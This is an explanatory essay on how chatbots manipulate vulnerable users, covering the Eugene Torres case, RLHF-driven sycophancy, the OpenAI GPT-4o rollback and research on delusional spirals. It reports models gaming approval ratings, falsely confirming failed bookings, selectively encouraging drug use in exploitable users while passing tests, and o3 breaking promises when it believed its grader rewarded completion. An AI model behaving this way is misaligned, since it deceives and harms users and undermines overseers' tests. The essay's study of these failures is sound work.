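# How chatbots harm users vulnerable to manipulation, and whether government ethical principles restrain their developers

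## What manipulation by a chatbot is, and who is vulnerable to it

Chatbots are computer programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them for work, study, advice and company. Some users have been harmed in ways that look like manipulation by another person, such as when flattery strengthened a false belief or emotional appeals made it hard to leave. The greatest concern is for people who are less able to resist, including children, isolated people and people in a mental health crisis. Governments have mostly responded with ethical principles, under which developers should respect autonomy and protect vulnerable people but face no penalty if they don't. It is unclear whether such principles can restrain companies that compete for users and revenue.

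Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, is one of the better-documented cases. According to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), he started using OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice, and in May 2025 began discussing with it the idea that the world is a computer simulation. Longreads (2025), excerpting Kashmir Hill's report for the New York Times, quotes a reply about the world he lived in: "It was built to contain you. But it failed. You're waking up." Torres spent the following week convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. He described his drugs and routines to the chatbot and received instructions to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine, a dissociative anaesthetic. He did so and also cut ties with friends and family. Torres and his mother say he had no history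 of mental illness that might explain the episode.

The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. His objection is fair about causation, since nobody can observe how the week would have gone without the chatbot. But feeding a delusion can also do serious damage, and it is enough to raise the question of manipulation.

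### From language model to companion

ChatGPT and similar products run on a large language model (LLM), a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can predict, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. At that stage the model is still poor at conversation and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To turn it into a chatbot, the company trains it further on examples of good replies and then on human judgements. People compare or rate alternative replies, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. This last step is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

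Training on user feedback helps make chatbots helpful and polite, but it can also make them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with, validate or flatter the user when that is not warranted. This can happen because users often give positive feedback to replies they find agreeable, as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, cite experiments in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones and agreed with users even on wrong arithmetic answers.

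A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot offered for almost any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, Anima or Nastia, is designed or marketed as a friend, partner or character the user can have a relationship with. The distinction depends on what the maker offers, not on how people use it. Torres, for example, used a general assistant, at first for spreadsheets. Developers have also built generative AI into mental health and life-advice tools, so some products are made for emotional support, though users also seek it from chatbots made for other purposes.

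The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent.

Many of these people respond to the software socially, as people did long before LLMs. Users of ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot, read understanding and empathy into its output, a reaction researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that fluent dialogue and memory-like personalisation intensify this effect until people treat a chatbot like a friend or a trusted expert. They add that knowing one is talking to a computer may not prevent this. If so, an on-screen notice that the user is talking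 to a machine is a weak protection.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

A man might ask a chatbot whether he should stop taking an anti-anxiety drug. A reply that sets out the evidence on dependence and withdrawal, in terms he can follow and check, is rational persuasion. A reply that cites an invented study is deception, because it plants a false belief. A reply could also manipulate him without saying anything false, by playing on his fear that doctors are holding him back or on his wish to be exceptional. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as does *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), one of the philosophical papers they draw on.

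Coercion narrows a person's options, typically by a threat, until only one makes sense, and the victim usually knows it is happening. El-Sayed and colleagues considered it largely hypothetical for AI systems in 2024. Nudging changes the setting in which someone chooses but leaves the options in place. Susser and colleagues judge whether a nudge is manipulative by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in reasoning or helps to correct one. By these criteria, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria probably is. They allow that the benefit might justify the manipulation.

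For AI systems, El-Sayed and colleagues offer a definition in three parts. An output is manipulative if

1. it is likely to shape, reinforce or change the user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences,
2. it does this by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and
3. it is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

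Because the definition includes the word "reinforce", a chatbot that strengthens a belief the user already held can meet it. So even if Gruber is right about what caused Torres's delusions, that does not exclude the case. The definition is hard to apply, as its source acknowledges. A fitness coach may give sound medical reasons for exercise while also shaming the client's body, and a long chat will often mix sound reasons with manipulation in the same way.

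Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Torres's case fits this account well at first. According to the part of Hill's report that Gruber quotes, he thought ChatGPT was a powerful search engine and did not know that it tended to flatter its users. His case fits less well later. Chandra and colleagues note that his transcripts show him coming to suspect that the chatbot was sycophantic, and the spiral continued anyway. A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that suspecting the influence falls far short of understanding how it works.

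Robert Noggle discusses the difficulty of defining manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Most people would call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Noggle sorts the rival theories into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. He proposes that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a choice against one's better judgement. No theory has won general agreement. For chatbots, it is probably enough to use what the theories share, which is that manipulation influences people by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons to consider.

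### Harm in the process, harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning and autonomy while they are being influenced. Outcome harm is what happens as a result, such as stopping medication, spending money or cutting off family. Either can occur without the other. An AI system might use good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Someone else might see through a manipulative reply and suffer no further harm.

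Susser and colleagues regard the process harm as the deeper of the two. They argue that even a well-meaning manipulator, who secretly steers a person towards exercise and hard work, does that person some harm by making their own motives opaque to them. They accept that the benefit can outweigh this harm, for instance when a life is in immediate danger. Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy must show this empirically. That demand seems reasonable, because a flattering sentence is much stronger evidence of a manipulative technique than of a particular reader losing the ability to think the matter through.

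Researchers also use this distinction to decide what to measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat process harm as present in all manipulation and outcome harm as a possible result. Their experiments at Google DeepMind measure manipulative cues separately from changes in what participants believe and do. Courts and grieving families care about outcomes, but outcomes depend heavily on the person. Encouragement to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process is easier to observe, and developers can look for it before releasing a product.

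### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional. Taken strictly, this means a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone, since an LLM can urge a man to leave his family without intending that he do so. Noggle describes a case that makes this conclusion hard to accept. An algorithm tests many versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones raise a target such as engagement. It could easily settle on tricks that everyone would call manipulation if a human designer had chosen them, and the user's position is the same either way. Some philosophers respond that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like".

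Other definitions do not require intent. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2021) hold that a language agent's communication can be manipulative without any intent to manipulate. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even human manipulators need not be aware of such an intent, as long as they aim to get their way and are reckless about how. Kenton and colleagues add that an observer often knows what objective a machine was meant to serve and can check whether the human's behaviour served it. They concede that their definition may include behaviour that many people would not call manipulation.

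*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) treats intent as part of manipulation without claiming that the system has a mind. It defines a system as having intent if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is difficult to test in a language model, because any picture of the world it has is implicit in its workings and hard to inspect.

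Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, proposes another criterion, indifference. Roughly, an influence is manipulative when its source does not care whether it shows the person good reasons. A model that has learned only to win approval would come close to meeting this criterion because of how it was trained, since bad reasons can win approval as easily as good ones. The legal paper *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) instead uses the designer's intention, the product's stated purpose or its foreseeable effects in place of the intention the machine lacks. It acknowledges that this becomes complicated when a system acts in ways its designer did not direct. Noggle mentions a looser version, on which a system is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

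Accounts of manipulation that don't require intent better describe what happens to users, because a person's reasoning can suffer equally whether or not the manipulation was intended. El-Sayed and colleagues left intent out of their definition of manipulative outputs, although Akbulut and colleagues, two of whom worked on both papers, later included the word "deliberately" in theirs. The carelessness view has a practical advantage for assigning blame, since it depends on what the company knew about its model's behaviour and what it did next, which an investigator can find out.

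### Who is vulnerable

A vulnerable user is less able than most to resist manipulation or bear its effects. Some vulnerability is lasting. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality and knowledge of the subject among the factors that affect how susceptible people are to persuasion. They also cite research in which human-like appeals worked especially well on people seeking social connection, which is relevant to companion chatbots.

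Circumstances can also make people temporarily vulnerable. The people in The Star's report who described being drawn into conspiracies and claims of AI sentience included a sleepless mother with an eight-week-old baby and a federal employee whose job was under threat. Software can detect when people are more vulnerable. Susser and colleagues recall that in 2017 an Australian newspaper published internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements. Detecting vulnerability through a chatbot requires less inference because users type their troubles into it.

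Products can also create vulnerability in people who had little before. Noggle observes that some manipulative tactics, such as gaslighting, make the target more vulnerable to the next attempt. Isolation has a similar effect. After Torres cut off his friends and family, he had fewer people who might contradict the chatbot.

Concern about chatbots centres on a handful of groups, for somewhat different reasons:

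- Children and teenagers have less experience of judging other people's motives, and their judgement is still developing.
- People with psychosis or mania may already have trouble testing a belief against reality, which makes agreement from a chatbot hazardous.
- People with suicidal thoughts may reason clearly enough and still have far more to lose from one bad reply.
- Isolated people have a stronger motive to keep talking and fewer people with whom to compare notes.
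- Older adults are a mixed group, and age alone says little; cognitive impairment, which becomes more common with age, can make it harder to remember, check and question what a chatbot has produced.

Many people belong to more than one of these groups, and some who are harmed belong to none. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even an ideally rational user could become confident of something false while talking to a sycophantic chatbot. It is better to think of vulnerability as a matter of degree than to divide people into fragile and safe.

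Calling people vulnerable can itself be disrespectful. Noggle discusses the writer Sarah Skwire's complaint against two economists who had described various sales practices as manipulative. Skwire accused them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves, and of seeing manipulation wherever consumers chose differently from how they would have chosen. Anyone who assumes that a lonely widower with a companion chatbot must be its victim is open to the same criticism, since he may know exactly what it is and prefer it to an evening alone. The objection is strong against inferring manipulation from a choice that an observer dislikes, but much weaker against showing how a particular technique, such as a false claim or an appeal to guilt, bypassed his judgement. The objection also limits remedies, because a chatbot that covertly steered him back towards human company for his own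 good would, on Susser and colleagues' account, be manipulating him too.

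## How training on user approval can teach a model to exploit some users

Training on user feedback can make a chatbot sycophantic. Users rate replies, for instance with a thumbs-up or a heart. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. It then adjusts the chatbot to produce more replies that the reward model scores highly. Users rate the adjusted chatbot's replies, and the cycle repeats.

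Meta has tried this on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training with "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can leave on replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples and combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, and one that gave them less weight received 9.7 per cent more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions.

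The chatbot's tone also became more bubbly. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they close a chat on a good note. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A cheerful goodbye does little harm. More worryingly, the reward model gave lower scores to proper refusals, since few people give a heart to a reply that turns them down.

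### Why approval rewards influence

A rating records how someone felt about a reply, given what they knew at the time. A chatbot can earn a better rating by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the person, leaving out bad news or hiding a mistake they cannot check. Training uses only the score, so it makes any behavior that scored well more common, whether or not the model planned it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the company optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. If the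 company optimises only lightly, this happens when agreeing replies have the higher average reward. To measure how often they do, the researchers took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

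A small advantage can grow quickly if the loop repeats. Suppose every agreeing reply earns the same reward, every correcting reply earns somewhat less, and the difference multiplied by β is 2. One round of training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with a false belief in 0.1 per cent of replies would do so in 0.7 per cent after one round, a change hardly anyone would notice. If each round starts from the latest model, the figure rises to 5 per cent after the second round, 29 per cent after the third and 75 per cent after the fourth.

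### The 2 per cent experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that the effects of such training can go well beyond flattery. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and behaved properly in nearly all of their tests. They trained it further with a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies marked good or bad. The usual methods need people to compare two replies to the same message, but companies mostly get thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual replies, which KTO can use. In each round, the current model held conversations with users simulated by other language models, the simulated users rated those conversations, and KTO adjusted the model.

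The researchers built four settings:

- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a temptation, such as drug use, and gives good ratings to a chatbot that supports it. The trained model encouraged drug use, theft and violence.
- **Booking help.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. The trained model falsely confirmed the booking or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
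- **Advice on actions.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot better afterwards. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
- **Politics.** A user's question gives away their opinion. The trained model agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model, developed them too.

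In the first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible in therapy conversations because many people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to relapse. The researchers therefore divided the users in that setting into two groups. Some had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. Only the first group rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when that group made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the other 98 per cent proper advice. It could also identify the exploitable users from other differences in the background text, without an outright statement that they were gullible.

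A made-up example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose 10,000 people tell a chatbot that they want to start drinking again, and 200 of them are exploitable. Sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 70 per cent of ordinary users and 20 per cent of exploitable ones. Encouragement to drink gets a thumbs-up from 10 per cent of ordinary users and 90 per cent of exploitable ones.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from 9,800 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 200 exploitable users | Total | Harmful replies |
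|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 6,860 | 40 | 6,900 | 0 |
| Encourages everyone to drink | 980 | 180 | 1,160 | 10,000 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 6,860 | 180 | 7,040 | 200 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower ratings, so training would soon stop it. The selective model earns 140 more thumbs-up than the sound one, so training favours it. Its averages look fine, with an approval rate of 70.4 per cent, compared with 69.0 for the sound model, and 98 per cent of its replies are sound. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations should expect to find about two harmful replies, which could be mistaken for isolated errors, and has a 13 per cent chance of finding none.

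The model can also gain without being certain who is exploitable. With these figures, it gains on average from encouragement whenever a user's words make it more than about 46 per cent likely that the user is exploitable. Because only 2 per cent of users are exploitable, a cue would have to be about 42 times as common among them as among everyone else to reach that threshold. A single remark is rarely that informative, but a long conversation full of personal detail might be.

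### Why the usual tests and remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models for sycophancy and toxic language using public tests. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than the original model, and when only 2 per cent of users in therapy talk were exploitable, there was no difference. The tests use general questions, without the personal cues that bring out the harmful behaviour. The researchers compare this behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but this one arose from ordinary training on ratings.

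The first of two remedies the researchers tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model was safer when it was still harmful.

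The other remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Filtering often helped, but in the booking setting it backfired. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, which users would soon have discovered was false, and learned to steer people away from booking at all. The researchers give the example of asking whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather. In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

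When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence of anything like intent. But a reviewer who reads these justifications could be reassured by them.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided what the exploitable users would reward and wrote prompts accordingly, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and the background descriptions made vulnerability easier to detect than it often is in real life. The researchers reply that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users sometimes reward harmful replies, and they point to a separate study in which training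 on feedback led models to mislead real human evaluators on lower-stakes questions. That seems a fair defence of the mechanism, but it leaves open how many real users are exploitable in this way and how well a commercial model could identify them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Part of this mechanism reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time. It published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. A more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

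OpenAI scores replies during training on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

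Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. It gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease and released the model.

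OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to give more weight to its testers' judgement.

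The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the model, and the update had rewarded the model for being liked. A company that trains and tests a model with the same measure will tend to see success even when the measure is wrong.

It is unclear how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and neither account reports a training run without that data. Neither account describes the model singling out vulnerable users, either. The updated GPT-4o seems to have flattered people fairly generally, which may be why the problem came to light within days. Selective behaviour like that in the simulations would have been much harder to notice. Restoring the earlier version did not end the problems, since Eugene Torres began discussing the simulated universe with ChatGPT afterwards, in May.

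### Other sources of sycophancy

Training on user approval may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After learning from example replies, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may matter more than users' tastes.

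*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, examined three collections of human preference judgements. It found that people favoured the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often when the user was in the right. One collection came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies from competing models. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 percentage points in that collection but lost by 2.3 points in one designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

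These results are evidence against the idea that ratings explain most sycophancy, but they are less reassuring about live user feedback, because someone who presses thumbs-up after being told they were right in a family quarrel is more like a Chatbot Arena voter than a recruited annotator. Shapira and colleagues also found that selecting the highest-scoring replies increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. A model's average sycophancy could therefore stay flat while it became more sycophantic on a third of the questions.

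Developers can also make a model sycophantic by training it to sound warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote several thousand chatbot replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. This training did not reward user approval. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

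The gap widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question. In one example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the belief, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests at similar rates, so a developer running only those tests would have missed the change. The study used questions with clear right answers and a fairly simple training method, so the size of the effect in commercial companions is uncertain. Its result for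 sadness is still troubling, because people in distress are a large share of the people who use warm chatbots.

Giving a model more information about the user can have a similar effect without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Profiles and stored memories could also give a model the cues it would need to tell one kind of user from another.

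### When a model learns to please its grader

Besides using thumbs-up ratings, developers train models on tasks such as programming, where an automated grader scores the result. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, asked whether such training teaches a model to do the task as intended or to satisfy the grader. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers distinguished them by changing what the model believed about the grader.

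Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the job only by breaking the promise. In a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed it rewarded honesty. In an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. During training, the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

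The evidence comes from a single training run, on model versions without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. It is unclear whether a chatbot trained on user ratings would learn to track its users in the same way. The study is more directly relevant to testing. If a model behaves well because it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour, passing a sycophancy test is weaker evidence of how it will treat a lonely user.

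### Training against sycophancy

One remedy, proposed by Shapira and colleagues, is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. They set the penalty just high enough to stop such agreement from rising above its level before preference training, and they prove that this changes the model less than any other way of meeting that condition. They have not yet trained a model with the penalty. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because a reply can endorse a belief through tone or selective framing. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

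Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, divide the reward into five terms. They argue that a single score does not distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores the evidence in front of it. The five terms reward resisting pressure, keeping to the supplied context, staying consistent, avoiding mere agreement and getting the facts right. This reward reduced sycophancy in all five models they trained, by up to 17 points on one public test, even though that test used a kind of pressure that the training had not included.

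Other proposals concern the training data. Yang and colleagues would start with the text and example replies that models learn from before preference training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data, so that training does not reward agreement where the user needs correcting. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training warm chatbots on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, though it is not yet known whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

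These remedies all target sycophancy in general, and a model that misbehaves with only a few users is harder to correct. The practical form of the agreement penalty uses one value of λ for every conversation. If agreeing with an exploitable user raised the reward by far more than λ, training would still increase agreement with that user, even while average agreement held steady. A separate penalty for each prompt would prevent this, but Shapira and colleagues think it would take too much computation at scale. Williams and colleagues recommend checking a model's replies on the same kind of conversations it trained on, because those contain the relevant cues. Normally only the developer has access to those conversations.

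## How long conversations can strengthen delusions and thoughts of self-harm

In the documented cases of delusion, people exchanged hundreds or thousands of messages with a chatbot, and their false beliefs grew as they did. A single flattering reply rarely does much damage. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other until the user is confident of something false. News reports often call this "AI psychosis", but Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, think the name overstates the symptoms. Most known cases involve delusions, often with grandiose or manic features, but without the hallucinations or disordered thought of a psychotic illness.

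### A model of the spiral

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether agreement alone could produce a spiral. In their model, a user is unsure about one yes-or-no question, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is that they are safe. The user starts out undecided, at 50 per cent for each answer, and the conversation then runs in rounds of four steps:

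1. The user voices an opinion, which depends on her current belief. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence that the user cannot see. They might be two of the day's headlines, one about a vaccine study and one about a child's reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two items, picked at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
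4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. It ranges from 0, for a chatbot that is always impartial, to 1, for one that always agrees with the user. As a rough guide to real products, Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50 to 70 per cent for several leading models. The simulated chatbot only supports whatever the user said last and has no plan to convince her of anything.

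A catastrophic spiral occurs if the user becomes at least 99 per cent confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. This level of confidence represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

Each piece of evidence is fairly weak, pointing towards danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. A user who thinks the chatbot is impartial therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, after each reply that points towards danger, and divides them by 1.5 after each reply that points towards safety. If she starts from even odds, she is 84 per cent confident of danger once replies for danger outnumber replies for safety by four, and 96 per cent confident once the surplus reaches eight. The threshold of 99 per cent confidence corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. A surplus of eleven leaves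 her just short of it, at 98.9 per cent, and a surplus of twelve takes her past it, to odds of about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²).

An impartial chatbot would seldom produce such a surplus, because only two in five of its replies point towards danger. A sycophantic chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user already believes. Suppose π is 0.5 and the user is 80 per cent confident of the danger. Half the replies are impartial and point to danger 40 per cent of the time, while the other half are sycophantic and do so 80 per cent of the time, which makes 60 per cent overall. Most replies point to danger once her confidence passes 60 per cent, and an undecided user reaches that level after a single reply pointing to danger.

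Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they happened in half of all conversations. In the other half, the user happened to lean toward the truth early on and became just as certain of it. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero.

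### Truthful chatbots and forewarned users

In the model, stopping the chatbot from inventing things reduces spirals but does not end them, because the chatbot can still choose which true item to mention. When vaccines are safe, one item picked at random points to danger 40 per cent of the time, but there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of two items does (1 − 0.6²). A chatbot that always picks the fact that suits the user's view can therefore keep reinforcing a false belief. By the same arithmetic as before, its replies become more likely to point to danger than to safety once the user is about 71 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, compared with 50 per cent for a chatbot that always agrees and is free to invent.

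The researchers then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She didn't know at first how sycophantic it was (π), so she estimated this from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5 they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, because a chatbot that agrees only some of the time stays credible enough to mislead. They declined at higher values because constant agreement is easy to spot.

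With the two remedies combined, forewarned users were more vulnerable to the truthful sycophant than to the one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge fully understands the prosecutor's strategy. Real warnings may work less well than the simulated one. In studies the researchers cite, some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

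The model is heavily simplified. Its user learns only from the chatbot, with no doctor, friend or newspaper to contradict it, and she does not get lonely or lose sleep. The chatbot repeats her opinion but never makes it grander. The researchers chose the numbers for plausibility, so the spiral rates are not forecasts. The simulations show that agreement alone can mislead even a careful reasoner, but only real conversations can show whether actual spirals work this way.

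### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

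The researchers chose these cases because they involved harm. Some participants answered a call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The results therefore describe what happens during delusional spirals but cannot be used to estimate how many users enter one.

Several of the spirals started innocently. One user was writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character and fell in love with the chatbot that played it. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had found a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third, unlike the simulated user, had outside information, and brought articles and other people's accounts as evidence against the chatbot's claims to be sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they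 were in danger for having discovered a suppressed truth.

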